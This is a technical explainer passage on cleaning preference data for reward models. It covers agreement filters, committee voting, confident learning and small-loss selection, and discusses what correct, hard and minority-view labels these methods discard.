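# What is lost when preference data are filtered by agreement among reward models

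## Reward models, agreement filters and the kinds of comparison they remove

Preference data consist of comparisons, each containing a prompt, two responses to it, and a label recording which response the annotator preferred. The annotator may be a person or a language model. Developers use these data to turn a language model that merely continues text into one that answers people in ways they find helpful. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) describes preference data as noisy and often labeled by language models.

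Annotators sometimes misread responses or click the wrong button, so developers often clean preference data before training on them. In one popular method, the developer trains or borrows several reward models (models that score responses, with higher scores for those people prefer) and drops the comparisons where the scores contradict the label or each other. Rules like this are agreement filters, as are rules that flip the label or give the comparison less weight instead of dropping it. The method is cheap because developers don't pay anyone to reread the dropped comparisons, but as a result they don't know whether those labels were wrong.

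### How a reward model learns from comparisons

A reward model is usually a language model with one small extra layer that outputs a single number for a prompt and response, as Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains. Nobody supplies the correct number. The model has to work out scores from comparisons alone, and the usual link between the two is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. For responses A and B with scores r_A and r_B:

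P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give each response a 50% probability of being preferred. For the higher-scoring response, a gap of 1 gives a probability of 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 4 gives 98%. The gap is the log-odds of that preference, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability.

Training adjusts the model so that the recorded labels become as probable as possible. For each comparison that means lowering

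loss = −ln σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

which amounts to logistic regression on score differences, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) puts it. The loss is 0.13 when the model already favours the chosen response by 2 points, 0.69 when the scores are level, and 2.13 when the model favours the rejected response by 2. The slope of the loss, which sets how hard a comparison pulls on the scores, rises over the same range from 0.12 to 0.88. So a label that the model rejects pulls about seven times as hard as one it comfortably accepts. This is why label errors can do damage out of proportion to their number. It also makes correct labels that the model rejects expensive to throw away, because the model has most left to learn from them.

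A reward model can represent disagreement among people even when most comparisons have only one label, because it learns from many similar comparisons. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes Bradley–Terry training as relying on patterns aggregated over similar samples. If a share p of the labels on similar comparisons favours one kind of response, the average loss is lowest when the reward gap is ln(p / (1 − p)), where the predicted probability equals p.

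The formula alone predicts that people will make frequent mistakes only when the two responses have close scores, but real annotators also make mistakes on obvious cases. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained reward models on people's choices between short clips of simulated robots and Atari games, and assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random. This caps the predicted probability of any choice at 95% and lets the model tolerate some errors without anyone having to find them. The formula also assumes that one scale of scores fits everybody. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists two ways people violate this assumption: their preferences can be circular (A over B, B over C, C over A), and different people want different things.

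### Margins, and two senses of agreement

The margin of a comparison, under a given reward model, is the score of the chosen response minus the score of the rejected one. A negative margin means that the model rejects the label. (Llama 2's developers used the same word for something else, a number reflecting how strongly the annotators preferred one response, which Lambert describes as an optional term in the loss.)

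It is better to compare reward models by their margins, the differences between the scores they give two responses to the same prompt, than by their raw scores. Adding the same constant to every score on a prompt changes none of the Bradley–Terry probabilities, so two equally good reward models may sit ten points apart on that prompt. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, point out that this makes the median or minimum score across an ensemble (a set of models used together) meaningless unless training fixes the constant. Subtracting one score from the other cancels the constant, so the differences that remain between models are real disagreement. *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024) trained ten reward models under identical conditions and found that they differed in the preferences they implied as well as in their scores, though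 much less on reasoning prompts.

An ensemble can agree in two senses. Label agreement means that the models rank the two responses as the recorded label does. Mutual agreement means that the models give similar margins to each other, regardless of the label. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, print a comparison with high mutual agreement and no label agreement. Their ten models gave it a mean margin of −5.86 with a standard deviation of 0.75, which is small enough that all ten margins must have been negative. A filter on mutual disagreement would drop this comparison only after dropping the paper's example of a strong and plainly correct preference, which had a standard deviation of 0.99.

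### Three common rules

Write m₁ to m_K for the margins that K reward models give one comparison, and m̄ for their mean. Most agreement filters drop the comparison under one of these conditions:

- Mean margin: m̄ < t, for some threshold t.
- Vote: more than K/2 of the margins are negative (majority), or all K of them are (unanimous).
- Spread: s > u, where s = √(Σ(m_k − m̄)² / K) is the standard deviation of the margins and u is a threshold.

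The mean-margin and vote rules test label agreement. The spread rule tests mutual agreement and takes no account of the label at all, since swapping the chosen and rejected responses reverses the sign of every margin and leaves s where it was. With t = 0 and u = 2, some made-up margins from three models give these results:

| Margins | Mean | Spread | Mean-margin rule | Majority vote | Unanimous vote | Spread rule |
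|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2.1, −2.0, −1.9 | −2.0 | 0.1 | drop | drop | drop | keep |
| −0.2, −0.1, 3.0 | 0.9 | 1.5 | keep | drop | keep | keep |
| 0.5, 4.0, 9.0 | 4.5 | 3.5 | keep | keep | keep | drop |

The thresholds matter as much as the rule. In *Clean First, Align Later*, a benchmark of cleaning methods, Yeh and Li (2025) set the mean-margin threshold as a percentile. They average the margins of eight models and treat the lowest 10, 20, 30 or 40% of comparisons as mislabelled. A percentile threshold removes that share of comparisons even when the data contain no errors. For the vote rules they use the votes of six public reward models, and they try flipping the suspect labels as well as removing them. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) also filters on label agreement, with two reward models. *MIRA* (2026), which trains video generators to show hands handling objects, uses a stricter vote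 among three automatic scores. A video can serve as the preferred one only if at least two scores vote for it and none votes against it. This step uses no human label, so the rule tests only whether the scores agree with each other.

A large spread can also be a reason to want a comparison. Christiano and colleagues sent their human annotators the pairs on which the ensemble's predictions varied most, which a spread rule would discard, though they found that this choice hurt performance on some tasks. *AERO* (2026), a method for spending a limited budget of expensive labels, also picks high-variance pairs for labelling. But it first excludes pairs whose predicted split is more even than about 71 to 29, on the view that these are intrinsically ambiguous and that more labels would not settle them. Uncertainty about what people prefer therefore differs from a confident prediction that they will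 split. The standard deviation of the margins measures only the uncertainty, and only as far as it shows up as disagreement between models.

### Five things a removed comparison may be

Much of the work on cleaning preference data divides comparisons into two kinds. Yeh and Li define a noisy dataset as a mixture of high-quality comparisons with reliable labels and low-quality ones, and cleaning as removing or correcting the low-quality ones. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) scored open preference datasets with an independent reward model and found that, in most task categories, the model gave the rejected response the higher score in a non-negligible share of pairs. It took these negative margins as support for filtering. But a negative margin shows only that the model and the label conflict, and five different kinds of comparison can produce one.

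It may be a label error, meaning a label the annotator would withdraw on a careful second look. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) built a dataset around that definition. Four annotators judged 500 sentence pairs, deciding whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and wrote a reason for each label. At least a month later they judged all the reasons, including their own, without being told who had written them. A label counted as an error if no annotator who had given it still stood by their reason. By that standard, 129 of 878 labels (15%) were errors.

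The researchers also used this dataset to test how well model statistics find such errors. When they ranked labels by the average probability that a small language model gave them over the course of its training, about 24 of the 100 most suspect labels were errors, against 15 expected by chance. Ranking by the spread of that probability found 23, and ranking by the other annotators' judgements found 47. The model statistics come from stages in one model's training, whereas an agreement filter would use several models, and 500 items is a small training set. Still, these statistics are similar to the mean-margin and spread rules, and they did poorly on mistakes that real annotators had made and later acknowledged.

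The comparison may also be a near-tie, with two responses so close in quality that the label is almost random. Christiano and colleagues let people mark two clips as equally good and split the label evenly between them. Lambert notes that even where annotators rate how much better one response is, developers most commonly reduce the rating to chosen and rejected, which makes a near-tie look like any other comparison. A mean-margin rule with t = 0 removes the near-ties whose mean margin is below zero, and a higher t removes most of them. A spread rule may remove none, because the models can all give margins close to zero. The loss is probably small, though not zero. Christiano and colleagues remark that ties still inform the reward model as long as they are not too common.

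In a hard comparison, the label is correct but the available models often get it wrong, perhaps because the better response is right on a point of expertise and the worse one is longer and tidier. Some developers look for such comparisons. *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026) runs four models that read images and text over a pool of instructions and keeps only those on which their answers disagree, the reverse of an agreement filter. The paper calls these instructions complex, ambiguous or edge cases. That description covers near-ties as well as hard comparisons, so selecting for disagreement cannot separate the two either.

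Minority-view labels sincerely record a preference that most annotators do not share, and the people who gave them would not change them on a second look. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) trains reward models for particular cultural minorities. It first scores a minority's comparisons with a reward model of global preferences, then keeps those with a negative margin, where the global model gives the
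 higher score to the response the annotator rejected, and discards the rest as generic. A negative margin is therefore treated as noise in one pipeline and as evidence of the preferences to be learned in another. With one label per comparison, there may be no way to tell from the data which reading is right. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* reports a proof that pairwise choices cannot reveal the mix of annotator types behind them, and that revealing it requires rankings of three or more responses.

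Finally, the prompt or the responses may differ in kind from the filtering models' training data. The margins in such a shifted comparison reflect that difference at least as much as the quality of the label. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models with nearly the same accuracy on familiar data diverged on unfamiliar text, so a spread rule will tend to flag these comparisons. They also found errors that every model in an ensemble shared. On text that produces shared errors, all the models can score the wrong response higher, and the spread rule will not flag the comparison.

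These kinds overlap (a shifted comparison can also be mislabelled), and the proportions in any real dataset are hard to know.

### An invented example

Suppose a developer has 10,000 comparisons (all numbers here are invented). On 7,000 easy comparisons, annotators give the wrong label 10% of the time, and the reward models always identify the better response. Another 1,000 are hard. Annotators again give the wrong label 10% of the time, and the models identify the better response 60% of the time, independently of the annotators' errors. On the last 2,000, people's preferences split 70 to 30. Each annotator records a sincere preference, and the models always pick the response the majority prefers. The developer drops every comparison whose label differs from the models' choice.

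| | Comparisons | Label errors removed | Correct or sincere labels removed | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 7,000 | 700 | 0 | 6,300 |
| Hard | 1,000 | 60 | 360 | 580 |
| Divided | 2,000 | 0 | 600 | 1,400 |
| Total | 10,000 | 760 | 960 | 8,280 |

The models are wrong on 40% of the hard comparisons, so they reject 360 of the 900 correct labels. They are right on the other 60%, so they reject 60 of the 100 flipped labels. The other 40 flipped labels remain because the models make the same mistake as the annotator.

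The filter removes 760 of the 800 label errors, or 95%, and lowers the share of errors in the data from 8% to less than half a percent. It also removes 360 correct hard labels and 600 minority-view labels, so only 44% of the 1,720 comparisons it removes are errors. A developer who tested the filter by planting known errors and counting how many disappeared would rate it as excellent but miss the loss of the other 960 comparisons.

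Filtering also changes what a reward model learns from the comparisons that remain. Before filtering, the labels on the divided comparisons kept the fitted log-odds at ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85. Afterwards, all 1,400 remaining labels point the same way, so the loss keeps falling as the score gap grows, and only a penalty on large scores or an early end to training limits the log-odds. The easy comparisons also lose their limit, which had been ln(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.2, but there the extra confidence is justified.

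One-sided labels also cause trouble in related methods. Direct preference optimisation trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, using a penalty to keep the model near its starting point. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) reports that Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues proposed an alternative in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, arguing that nearly unanimous preferences make direct preference optimisation overfit and ignore this penalty.

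*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) also calculates the squared error of a reward model that always picks the majority's answer. For a 70 to 30 split, this is 0.3² = 0.09 per comparison. An ensemble of eight weaker models, fitted to the observed vote shares, came closer to those shares than any such single model could. *AERO*'s rule for ambiguous pairs would exclude all 2,000 divided comparisons, including the majority labels, if its models predicted the split correctly, because 70 to 30 falls just inside its band. This would discard more data, but it would not make a divided public look unanimous.

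A more cautious rule, which drops a label only when three models all reject it, reduces part of the loss. Suppose that each model is right on 60% of the hard comparisons and that their mistakes are independent. All three are then wrong together on 6.4% of the hard comparisons, so the filter removes about 58 correct hard labels instead of 360. It still removes about 722 of the 800 errors. If the three models make the same mistakes, the filter again removes 360 correct hard labels. It removes the 600 minority-view labels in either case, because models that have each learned the majority's preference will all reject them.

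## Committees of classifiers that vote on mislabelled data

Researchers were cleaning data by vote long before reward models existed. In *Identifying Mislabeled Training Data*, Brodley and Friedl (1999) had three learning algorithms vote on every label in a dataset and removed the examples whose labels lost the vote. Such a group is a committee, whose members differ in learning algorithm, base model or training data. The task was classification, in which a model sorts each example into one of several fixed categories. Filters are easier to test on classification data than on preference data, because a person can often recheck the picture or document and settle what it shows. Later researchers did so for thousands of flagged labels.

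### How the committee votes

A model tends to repeat the labels it trained on, including the wrong ones, so it is poor at detecting errors in them. Brodley and Friedl therefore used cross-validation. They split the training data into four parts, trained each of three algorithms on three parts, and used it to predict the labels in the fourth. After four rounds, every example had three predictions from models that had not trained on it. Each prediction that differed from the recorded label counted as a vote to remove the example. The majority filter required at least two such votes, and the consensus filter required all three. They then trained a new classifier on the remaining examples.

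The three algorithms work differently. A decision tree applies a series of tests to an example's features, a nearest-neighbour classifier copies the label of the most similar training example, and a linear machine computes a weighted sum of the features for each category and picks the category with the highest sum. The idea was that any model should predict something other than a wrong label, whereas only some models might misclassify a correctly labelled but unusual example. The consensus filter keeps such an example if at least one algorithm can learn it.

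### Majority against consensus

Take a label with two possible values, as in a preference comparison, and three models that each get the answer wrong with probability e, independently of one another. If the recorded label is good, a model votes to remove it only when the model is wrong. If the label is bad, a model votes to remove it only when the model is right. With e = 0.3:

- Consensus drops a good label with probability e³ = 2.7%.
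- Consensus misses a bad label with probability 1 − (1 − e)³ = 65.7%.
- Majority drops a good label with probability 3e²(1 − e) + e³ = 21.6%.
- Majority misses a bad label with the same probability, 21.6%, since this also takes two or three wrong models.

For 1,000 labels of which 100 are bad, this gives:

| | Consensus | Majority |
|---|---|---|
| Good labels dropped | 24 | 194 |
| Bad labels dropped | 34 | 78 |
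| Bad labels as a share of those dropped | 59% | 29% |
| Bad labels as a share of those kept | 7% | 3% |

The majority filter leaves cleaner data, even though most of the labels it drops are good. Adding two more models of the same quality lowers both of its error rates to 16.3%. The consensus filter would then drop only 0.2% of good labels but miss 83% of bad ones, so a large committee of independent voters that must be unanimous removes almost nothing. If the voters share errors, the committee behaves more like a single voter.

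### What the first filters removed

Brodley and Friedl used five datasets: 3,398 locations on a land-cover map, 690 credit card applications, 2,310 and 2,056 patches of pixels from two sets of outdoor photographs, and 3,833 days of Australian bush fire records. Nobody knew which of the original labels were wrong, so Brodley and Friedl added errors. For each dataset they picked pairs of categories that people plausibly confuse, such as grassland and wooded grassland, and swapped labels within those pairs at rates from 5% to 40%. They did not change the test labels.

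On the land-cover data, a swap rate of 20% (about 14% of all training labels) cut the accuracy of the nearest-neighbour classifier from 87.3% to 76.5%. Consensus filtering raised it to 82.8% and majority filtering to 85.0%. Skipping the filter and letting the three classifiers vote on each test example gave 80.1%. Majority filters did better on average across the datasets, so Brodley and Friedl concluded that keeping bad labels had hurt more than losing good ones. They recommended majority filters where data are plentiful and consensus filters where they are scarce.

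The filters' errors followed the pattern predicted by the arithmetic. At the same 20% rate, the consensus filter dropped 7% of the unaltered labels and missed 42% of the altered ones, while the majority filter dropped 20% and missed 18%. But given their error rates on the test data, the three algorithms would have unanimously rejected only about 2% of the unaltered labels if they had erred independently. The 7% figure suggests that either the algorithms shared mistakes or some of the unaltered labels were already wrong.

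The experiment can't separate these explanations. At the lowest noise level on the land-cover data, the majority filter removed an average of 569 labels, only 101 of which were deliberate errors. Brodley and Friedl counted the other 468 as good data thrown away, but noted that the original data might have contained errors. They also warned that an exception to a general rule can look just like a mislabelled example, and called telling the two apart a key question for future work. Verbaeten and Van Assche (2003) wrote that many such filters actually remove outliers, which include surprising but correct data.

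The fire records are the worst case. Before any labels were swapped, the training data held on average 972 days with a fire, graded by severity, and the majority filter kept 49 of them. Yet a decision tree trained on the filtered data was more accurate than one trained on the unfiltered data, at 70.6% against 62.0%. About 70% of all days had no fire, so a classifier can score that well by always predicting "no fire", and test accuracy alone would make the filter look successful. Brodley and Friedl suspected that the weather measurements could not distinguish the grades of fire, or that the grades were too subjective for any filter to work.

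### People check the flagged labels

Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, replaced the votes with the probabilities of a single model. Their method also starts with predictions for examples the model has not trained on. It then sets a threshold for each category, equal to the average probability the model gives that category on examples that carry its label. If the average is 0.9 for "cat" and 0.6 for "lynx", a picture labelled "cat" counts as a probable lynx when the model gives "lynx" a probability of 0.65. The lower threshold for "lynx" allows for a model that generally gives lower probabilities to lynxes. If several categories pass their thresholds, the method picks the most probable one.

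These counts give an estimate of how many examples labelled as each category belong to another. The method assumes that the chance of a labelling mistake depends only on the true category, not on the particular example. This assumption is convenient, but it doesn't account for the possibility that annotators and models may both struggle with the same odd pictures.

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, applied confident learning to ten widely used datasets and then asked people about the labels it flagged. Five paid workers looked at each example and chose between the recorded label, the model's alternative, both or neither. The label counted as an error if fewer than three of them saw the recorded category alone. On average across the datasets, the workers confirmed 51% of the flagged labels, but the share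 ranged from 15% to 90%:

| Dataset | Contents | Flagged labels checked | Confirmed as errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits | 100 | 15% |
| Caltech-256 | photographs | 2,360 | 19% |
| CIFAR-10 | small photographs | 275 | 20% |
| CIFAR-100 | small photographs | 2,235 | 26% |
| ImageNet | photographs | 5,440 | 54% |
| IMDB | film reviews | 1,310 | 55% |
| Amazon Reviews | product reviews | 1,000 | 73% |
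| QuickDraw | doodles | 2,500 | 75% |
| 20news | newsgroup posts | 93 | 88% |
| AudioSet | sound clips | 307 | 90% |

The workers upheld the original label for the unconfirmed half of the flagged examples. Those printed in the paper are mostly unusual views of ordinary things, such as part of an old sewing machine, an aeroplane seen from its own cockpit and a badly drawn 5. Their equivalent in preference data would be hard comparisons. The paper gives no count of how many unconfirmed flags were of this kind, so the pictures illustrate the problem but don't show how common it is.

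Some of the "confirmed" errors may not be label errors. On ImageNet, the workers agreed on the model's alternative for only about half of the confirmed errors. For the rest, they saw both objects, saw neither, or could not agree. Among the confirmed errors in the IMDB film reviews, 76% had no majority for either label. In those cases, the workers showed only that strangers reading the text could not agree on whether the review was positive. The IMDB labels come from the reviewers' own ratings, which the reviewers would presumably stand by, in which case the labels are not errors.

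Checking only the flagged labels also cannot reveal the errors that the method missed. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller had experts examine 934 flagged and 1,000 unflagged ImageNet pictures, spending about 67 seconds on each, compared with the workers' 5. The experts found errors in 41% of the flagged pictures and 16% of the unflagged ones (counting pictures that also showed a second category). Flagged pictures were 2.6 times as likely to have an error. But the method had left 89% of the pictures unflagged, so at these rates roughly three quarters of the errors were in unflagged pictures. On CIFAR-10, *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) likewise reports a mismatch between the errors that people recognise and those that confident learning flags.

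### Sixty-six voters and 400,000 documents

Two audits from 2026 had much better information about which labels were wrong. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures and found about 12% of the original labels incorrect. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, then used this relabelling to see what 66 image classifiers reject. Guo was studying benchmarks that deliberately keep the pictures models get wrong, but the same pictures are the ones that a voting filter would remove. The last column below follows from Guo's other figures:

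| Who must reject the label | Share of pictures rejected | Wrong labels among them | Share of all wrong labels caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| One standard classifier (ResNet-50) | 24% | 28% | 59% |
| At least 40 of 66 | 15% | 38% | 50% |
| At least 50 of 66 | 11% | 42% | 44% |
| All 66 | 4% | 61% | 21% |

A stricter vote is right more often but catches fewer wrong labels, as expected from the arithmetic. If the 66 models made their errors independently, they would almost never all reject a correct label, but they did so about 700 times. In 26% of the unanimous rejections, the label was correct but the picture showed several labelled objects, and a model could name one of the others. Another 11%, the clearest hard examples, were correctly labelled pictures of a single object that no model recognised.

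Ranking the pictures by the average probability that the 66 classifiers gave the recorded label, and removing the same number from the bottom, produced a similar set. It shared 77% of its pictures with the set rejected unanimously, and 58% of its labels were wrong. So for a large committee, the choice between a unanimous vote and a cutoff on the mean may matter less than how many examples the developer removes. The percentages of wrong labels also depend on who did the relabelling. An earlier relabelling of the same pictures agreed with the new one on whether a label was right only 86% of the time, and according to the earlier one, 69% of the unanimously rejected pictures had wrong labels.

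Guo also tried the vote on a dataset of questions about pictures, where ten people had answered each question and the most common answer became the official one. Fewer than half of the ten had given the official answer on 19% of all questions, and on 66% of the questions where none of the six models gave it. The unanimous vote here picked out questions on which people disagreed, and many of those have no mistaken label to remove.

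In *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, Larson and Leach (2026) checked an entire dataset by hand. It contains 400,000 scanned pages from tobacco litigation, sorted into 16 document types. Seven students worked on it for about two years and found roughly 10.5% of the labels wrong. Larson and Leach also ran confident learning on the 40,000 test pages with eleven models. Between 40% and 57% of the flagged labels were wrong or doubtful, close to the 2021 average, but the flags caught only 10% to 23% of all the wrong or doubtful labels. Flagging every page where the model's prediction differed from the label, which is Brodley and Friedl's test with a single voter, caught 24% to 38%.

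The method missed so many errors because they followed a pattern. Nearly a third of the pages labelled as letters were mislabelled, and most of those that the reviewers could relabel were memos. The training data contained the same errors, so the models learned to classify such memos as letters with high confidence. LayoutLMv3, the most accurate of the eleven models when scored against the original labels, caught the fewest errors, probably because it had learned the mislabelling pattern best.

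## Training on low-loss examples first

A model that trains on wrong labels for long enough will reproduce them, which is why Brodley and Friedl checked each label with models that had not trained on it. Small-loss selection instead filters labels during training. It treats the examples with the lowest loss as clean and ignores the rest, before the network memorises the errors. Researchers developed it for image classifiers and later applied it to reward models with few changes.

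### Why a low loss suggests a correct label

A low loss early in training is better evidence that a label is right than a low loss at the end, which is no evidence because a large neural network can eventually fit even random labels. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) gave random labels to 20% to 80% of the training examples in two image datasets. Accuracy on new, correctly labelled pictures peaked before the networks had fitted most of their training data, then fell as they fitted the rest. The networks had learned common patterns first and memorised the random labels afterwards.

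The survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024) explains why networks tend to learn correctly labelled examples early. Correctly labelled pictures of one category push the network's weights in similar directions, so their effects add up, while wrong labels push in inconsistent directions and partly cancel out. But when annotators repeat the same mistake, as with the memos labelled as letters in RVL-CDIP, the wrong labels form a pattern that a network can also learn early.

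Networks also fit some correctly labeled examples late. Arpit and colleagues trained a network for a single pass through unaltered data 100 times, with different starting weights and data orders. The network classified many examples correctly in almost every run and others incorrectly in almost every run. So early in training, a hard example with a correct label can have as high a loss as a mislabeled one, whatever the random seed.

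### Two networks that choose for each other

Han, Yao and colleagues (2018), in *Co-teaching*, built a training method on this difference in timing. If a single network chooses its own training data, any error it accepts makes it more likely to accept similar errors later. Co-teaching therefore trains two networks side by side, with the same architecture but different random starting weights. For each batch of 128 pictures:

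1. Each network computes its loss on every picture.
2. Each network selects a share R of the pictures, those with the lowest loss.
3. Each network updates its weights using only the pictures that the other one selected.

The share R shrinks over the first ten passes through the data:

R(T) = 1 − τ · min(T/10, 1)

Here T is the pass number and τ is the final drop rate. Han and colleagues set τ equal to the noise rate, which they assumed they knew. When 45% of the labels are wrong, the networks drop 22.5% of each batch on the fifth pass and 45% from the tenth pass on, which leaves about 70 of the 128 pictures in a batch. The networks can safely train on nearly every picture at the start because they have not yet memorised the wrong labels.

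To test the method, Han and colleagues added label errors to three image datasets that they treated as clean. Symmetric noise changes a label to any other category at random. Pair noise always changes it to one particular category, to imitate people confusing two similar things. The table shows accuracy on unaltered test images. The version of MentorNet tested here uses a single network to select low-loss examples.

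| Dataset | Noise | Ordinary training | MentorNet | Co-teaching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | pair, 45% | 56.5% | 80.9% | 87.6% |
| MNIST | symmetric, 50% | 66.1% | 90.1% | 91.3% |
| MNIST | symmetric, 20% | 94.1% | 96.7% | 97.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | pair, 45% | 49.5% | 58.1% | 72.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | symmetric, 50% | 48.9% | 71.1% | 74.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | symmetric, 20% | 76.3% | 80.8% | 82.3% |

Most of the improvement came from selecting low-loss examples, and the second network mattered most under heavy pair noise. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, Co-teaching beat ordinary training by less than 3 points under pair noise. With 20% symmetric noise, a method that keeps every example and adjusts the loss for estimated error rates beat Co-teaching on all three datasets.

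Han and colleagues also varied the drop rate on MNIST. With 45% pair noise, dropping 56% of each batch instead of 45% raised accuracy from 87.6% to 97.9%, but dropping 67.5% reduced it to 69.5%. Since only 45% of the labels were wrong, dropping 56% must have discarded at least a fifth of the correct ones. This does little harm with handwritten digits, because thousands of similar examples remain. Test accuracy can therefore improve even when a filter discards a lot of correct data, at least when those data are redundant.

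The paper refers to "clean (easy) instances" and "noisy (hard) instances", as though clean meant easy and noisy meant hard. This is nearly true when labels are flipped at random on simple images. *Beyond Synthetic Noise* (2019) pointed out that earlier controlled studies had used only synthetic label noise. It built a benchmark with known proportions of real label errors from the web, so that researchers could check whether the findings held.

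### Two reward models that choose for each other

Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Two Minds Better Than One*, adapted the idea to preference data and called the result Collaborative Reward Modeling. They first tracked each comparison's loss over several passes of ordinary training and sorted the comparisons into three groups. Robust comparisons had a low loss. Non-robust ones had a high loss, and the model's predictions usually contradicted their labels. Ambiguous ones had a loss that varied a lot, with predictions close to chance.

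Zhang and colleagues treat the last two groups as noise, although they found that the ambiguous group included pairs that people struggle to tell apart. In their ambiguous example, a user announces that they are marrying their sister, and both responses offer congratulations. This looks more like a near-tie than a label error. In their non-robust example, a user asks for a good place to hide evidence, and the annotator preferred practical advice to a refusal. That preference may be a mistake, but the dataset covers both helpfulness and harmlessness, and someone judging only helpfulness could have chosen the advice on purpose.

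They then trained language models against reward models built from each group, using subsets half the size of the full dataset. GPT-4 compared the language models' responses with reference answers. On prompts testing harmlessness, the model trained with robust comparisons won 64% of the time and lost 18%, against 40% and 21% with the full dataset. The model trained with only non-robust comparisons won 34% and lost 20%. This would be surprising if most of the non-robust labels were wrong, because the reward model should then have learned to prefer the worse responses. On helpfulness, though, the model trained with non-robust comparisons lost more often than it won (30% against 20%).

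In the first part of the training method, "peer review", two reward models each pick the lowest-loss comparisons in a batch for the other to learn from, as in Co-teaching. The comparisons with the lowest losses are those with the largest margins, so peer review is an agreement filter that checks label agreement again in every batch. The second part, a curriculum, sorts all comparisons from the largest margin to the smallest at the start of each pass, so that the two models train on easy cases first and progress at a similar pace. If the batches follow this order, each one holds comparisons of similar difficulty, so the models drop some comparisons even from the easiest batch and keep most of those in the hardest.

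Zhang and colleagues drop 20% of each batch when they have flipped none or 20% of the labels, and 30% when they have flipped 40%. In the last case, at least a seventh of the comparisons they train on still have flipped labels. For real data, they suggest estimating the noise rate by having experts or a stronger language model relabel a random 5% of the comparisons.

The main result is a gain of up to 9.94 points on RewardBench when 40% of training labels are flipped. RewardBench is a standard test of how often a reward model scores the better response higher. This result comes from reward models trained on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human preferences. The table also includes results for Skywork-Reward, a more carefully selected dataset.

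| Training data | Labels flipped | Ordinary training | Collaborative training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 0% | 66.5% | 77.6% | 11.1 |
| HH-RLHF | 20% | 65.8% | 76.2% | 10.4 |
| HH-RLHF | 40% | 64.4% | 74.4% | 9.9 |
| Skywork-Reward | 0% | 83.9% | 86.2% | 2.3 |
| Skywork-Reward | 20% | 69.4% | 78.8% | 9.4 |
| Skywork-Reward | 40% | 60.6% | 69.4% | 8.8 |

The gain on Skywork-Reward grows when there are flipped labels to remove, as expected, but the gain on HH-RLHF is largest when there are none, so removing deliberate flips can't account for most of it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the original data contain natural errors. The method may also help by dropping near-ties or by changing the order in which the models see the data.

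The HH-RLHF gain came mostly from the reasoning part of RewardBench. With no flips, accuracy on reasoning rose from 64% to 82%, while accuracy on Chat Hard, a set of deliberately difficult comparisons, stayed at 48%. With 40% flips, reasoning accuracy rose from 72% to 86% and Chat Hard accuracy fell from 44% to 35%. Chat Hard accuracy also fell on Skywork-Reward with 40% flips, from 59% to 54%. Chat Hard contains only a few hundred comparisons, so chance may explain part of these drops, but one would expect them if the filter were removing hard comparisons along with the errors.

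Zhang and colleagues also tested the parts of their method separately. With 40% of the HH-RLHF labels flipped, a single reward model that filtered its own data reached 67.6%, and two models that exchanged selections without the curriculum reached about 72%. Using two different base models added little. With no labels flipped, a Llama model paired with a Qwen model of similar size scored 78.8%, against 77.6% for two Llama models and 77.2% for two Qwen models. Among larger models, the mixed pair scored 85.1%, below the 86.2% of two Qwen models. *TREND* (2025), a related method for reinforcement learning from preferences, has three reward models select low-loss comparisons for one another. The models differ only in their starting weights and the order of their data.

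### What a flip experiment leaves out

Researchers who flip labels know only which ones they changed, just as Brodley and Friedl knew only which errors they had added. They count every other label as clean, including the original errors, near-ties, hard comparisons and minority-view labels. If a filter removes correct hard comparisons, the harm can appear only as lower accuracy on the test data, which may contain few such comparisons. RewardBench uses comparisons where one response is verifiably better, so ignoring a minority's preferences doesn't lower a reward model's score on it.

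Flipping a label that was already wrong corrects it. If a quarter of the labels were wrong before flipping, a quarter of the random flips are corrections, though the experiment counts them as errors. Likewise, flipping a minority-view label produces the label that most annotators would have given, so the flipped label will match the ranking of a reward model that has learned the majority's preference.

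Random flips are also easier to find than many real mistakes. They are equally likely on every kind of comparison, so if most comparisons are easy, most flips fall on easy ones, where a reward model assigns the flipped label a high loss. A tired annotator is more likely to make mistakes when the responses are long or the subject is difficult, and the model's predictions are also less reliable on those comparisons.

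### Why random flips do limited harm

Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, flipped labels in four preference datasets and trained four kinds of reward model on them, with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. They report that performance holds up until 30–40% of the labels are flipped. With 30% flipped, the models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy, and in most cases more than 90%. Keeping 79% is a larger loss than it appears, because guessing already gives 50% accuracy. A model whose best accuracy is 70%, for example, would fall to about 55%.

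The Bradley–Terry model shows why the damage is limited. Suppose that a share p of labels would favour response A, and that someone then flips each label with probability f. The share favouring A becomes

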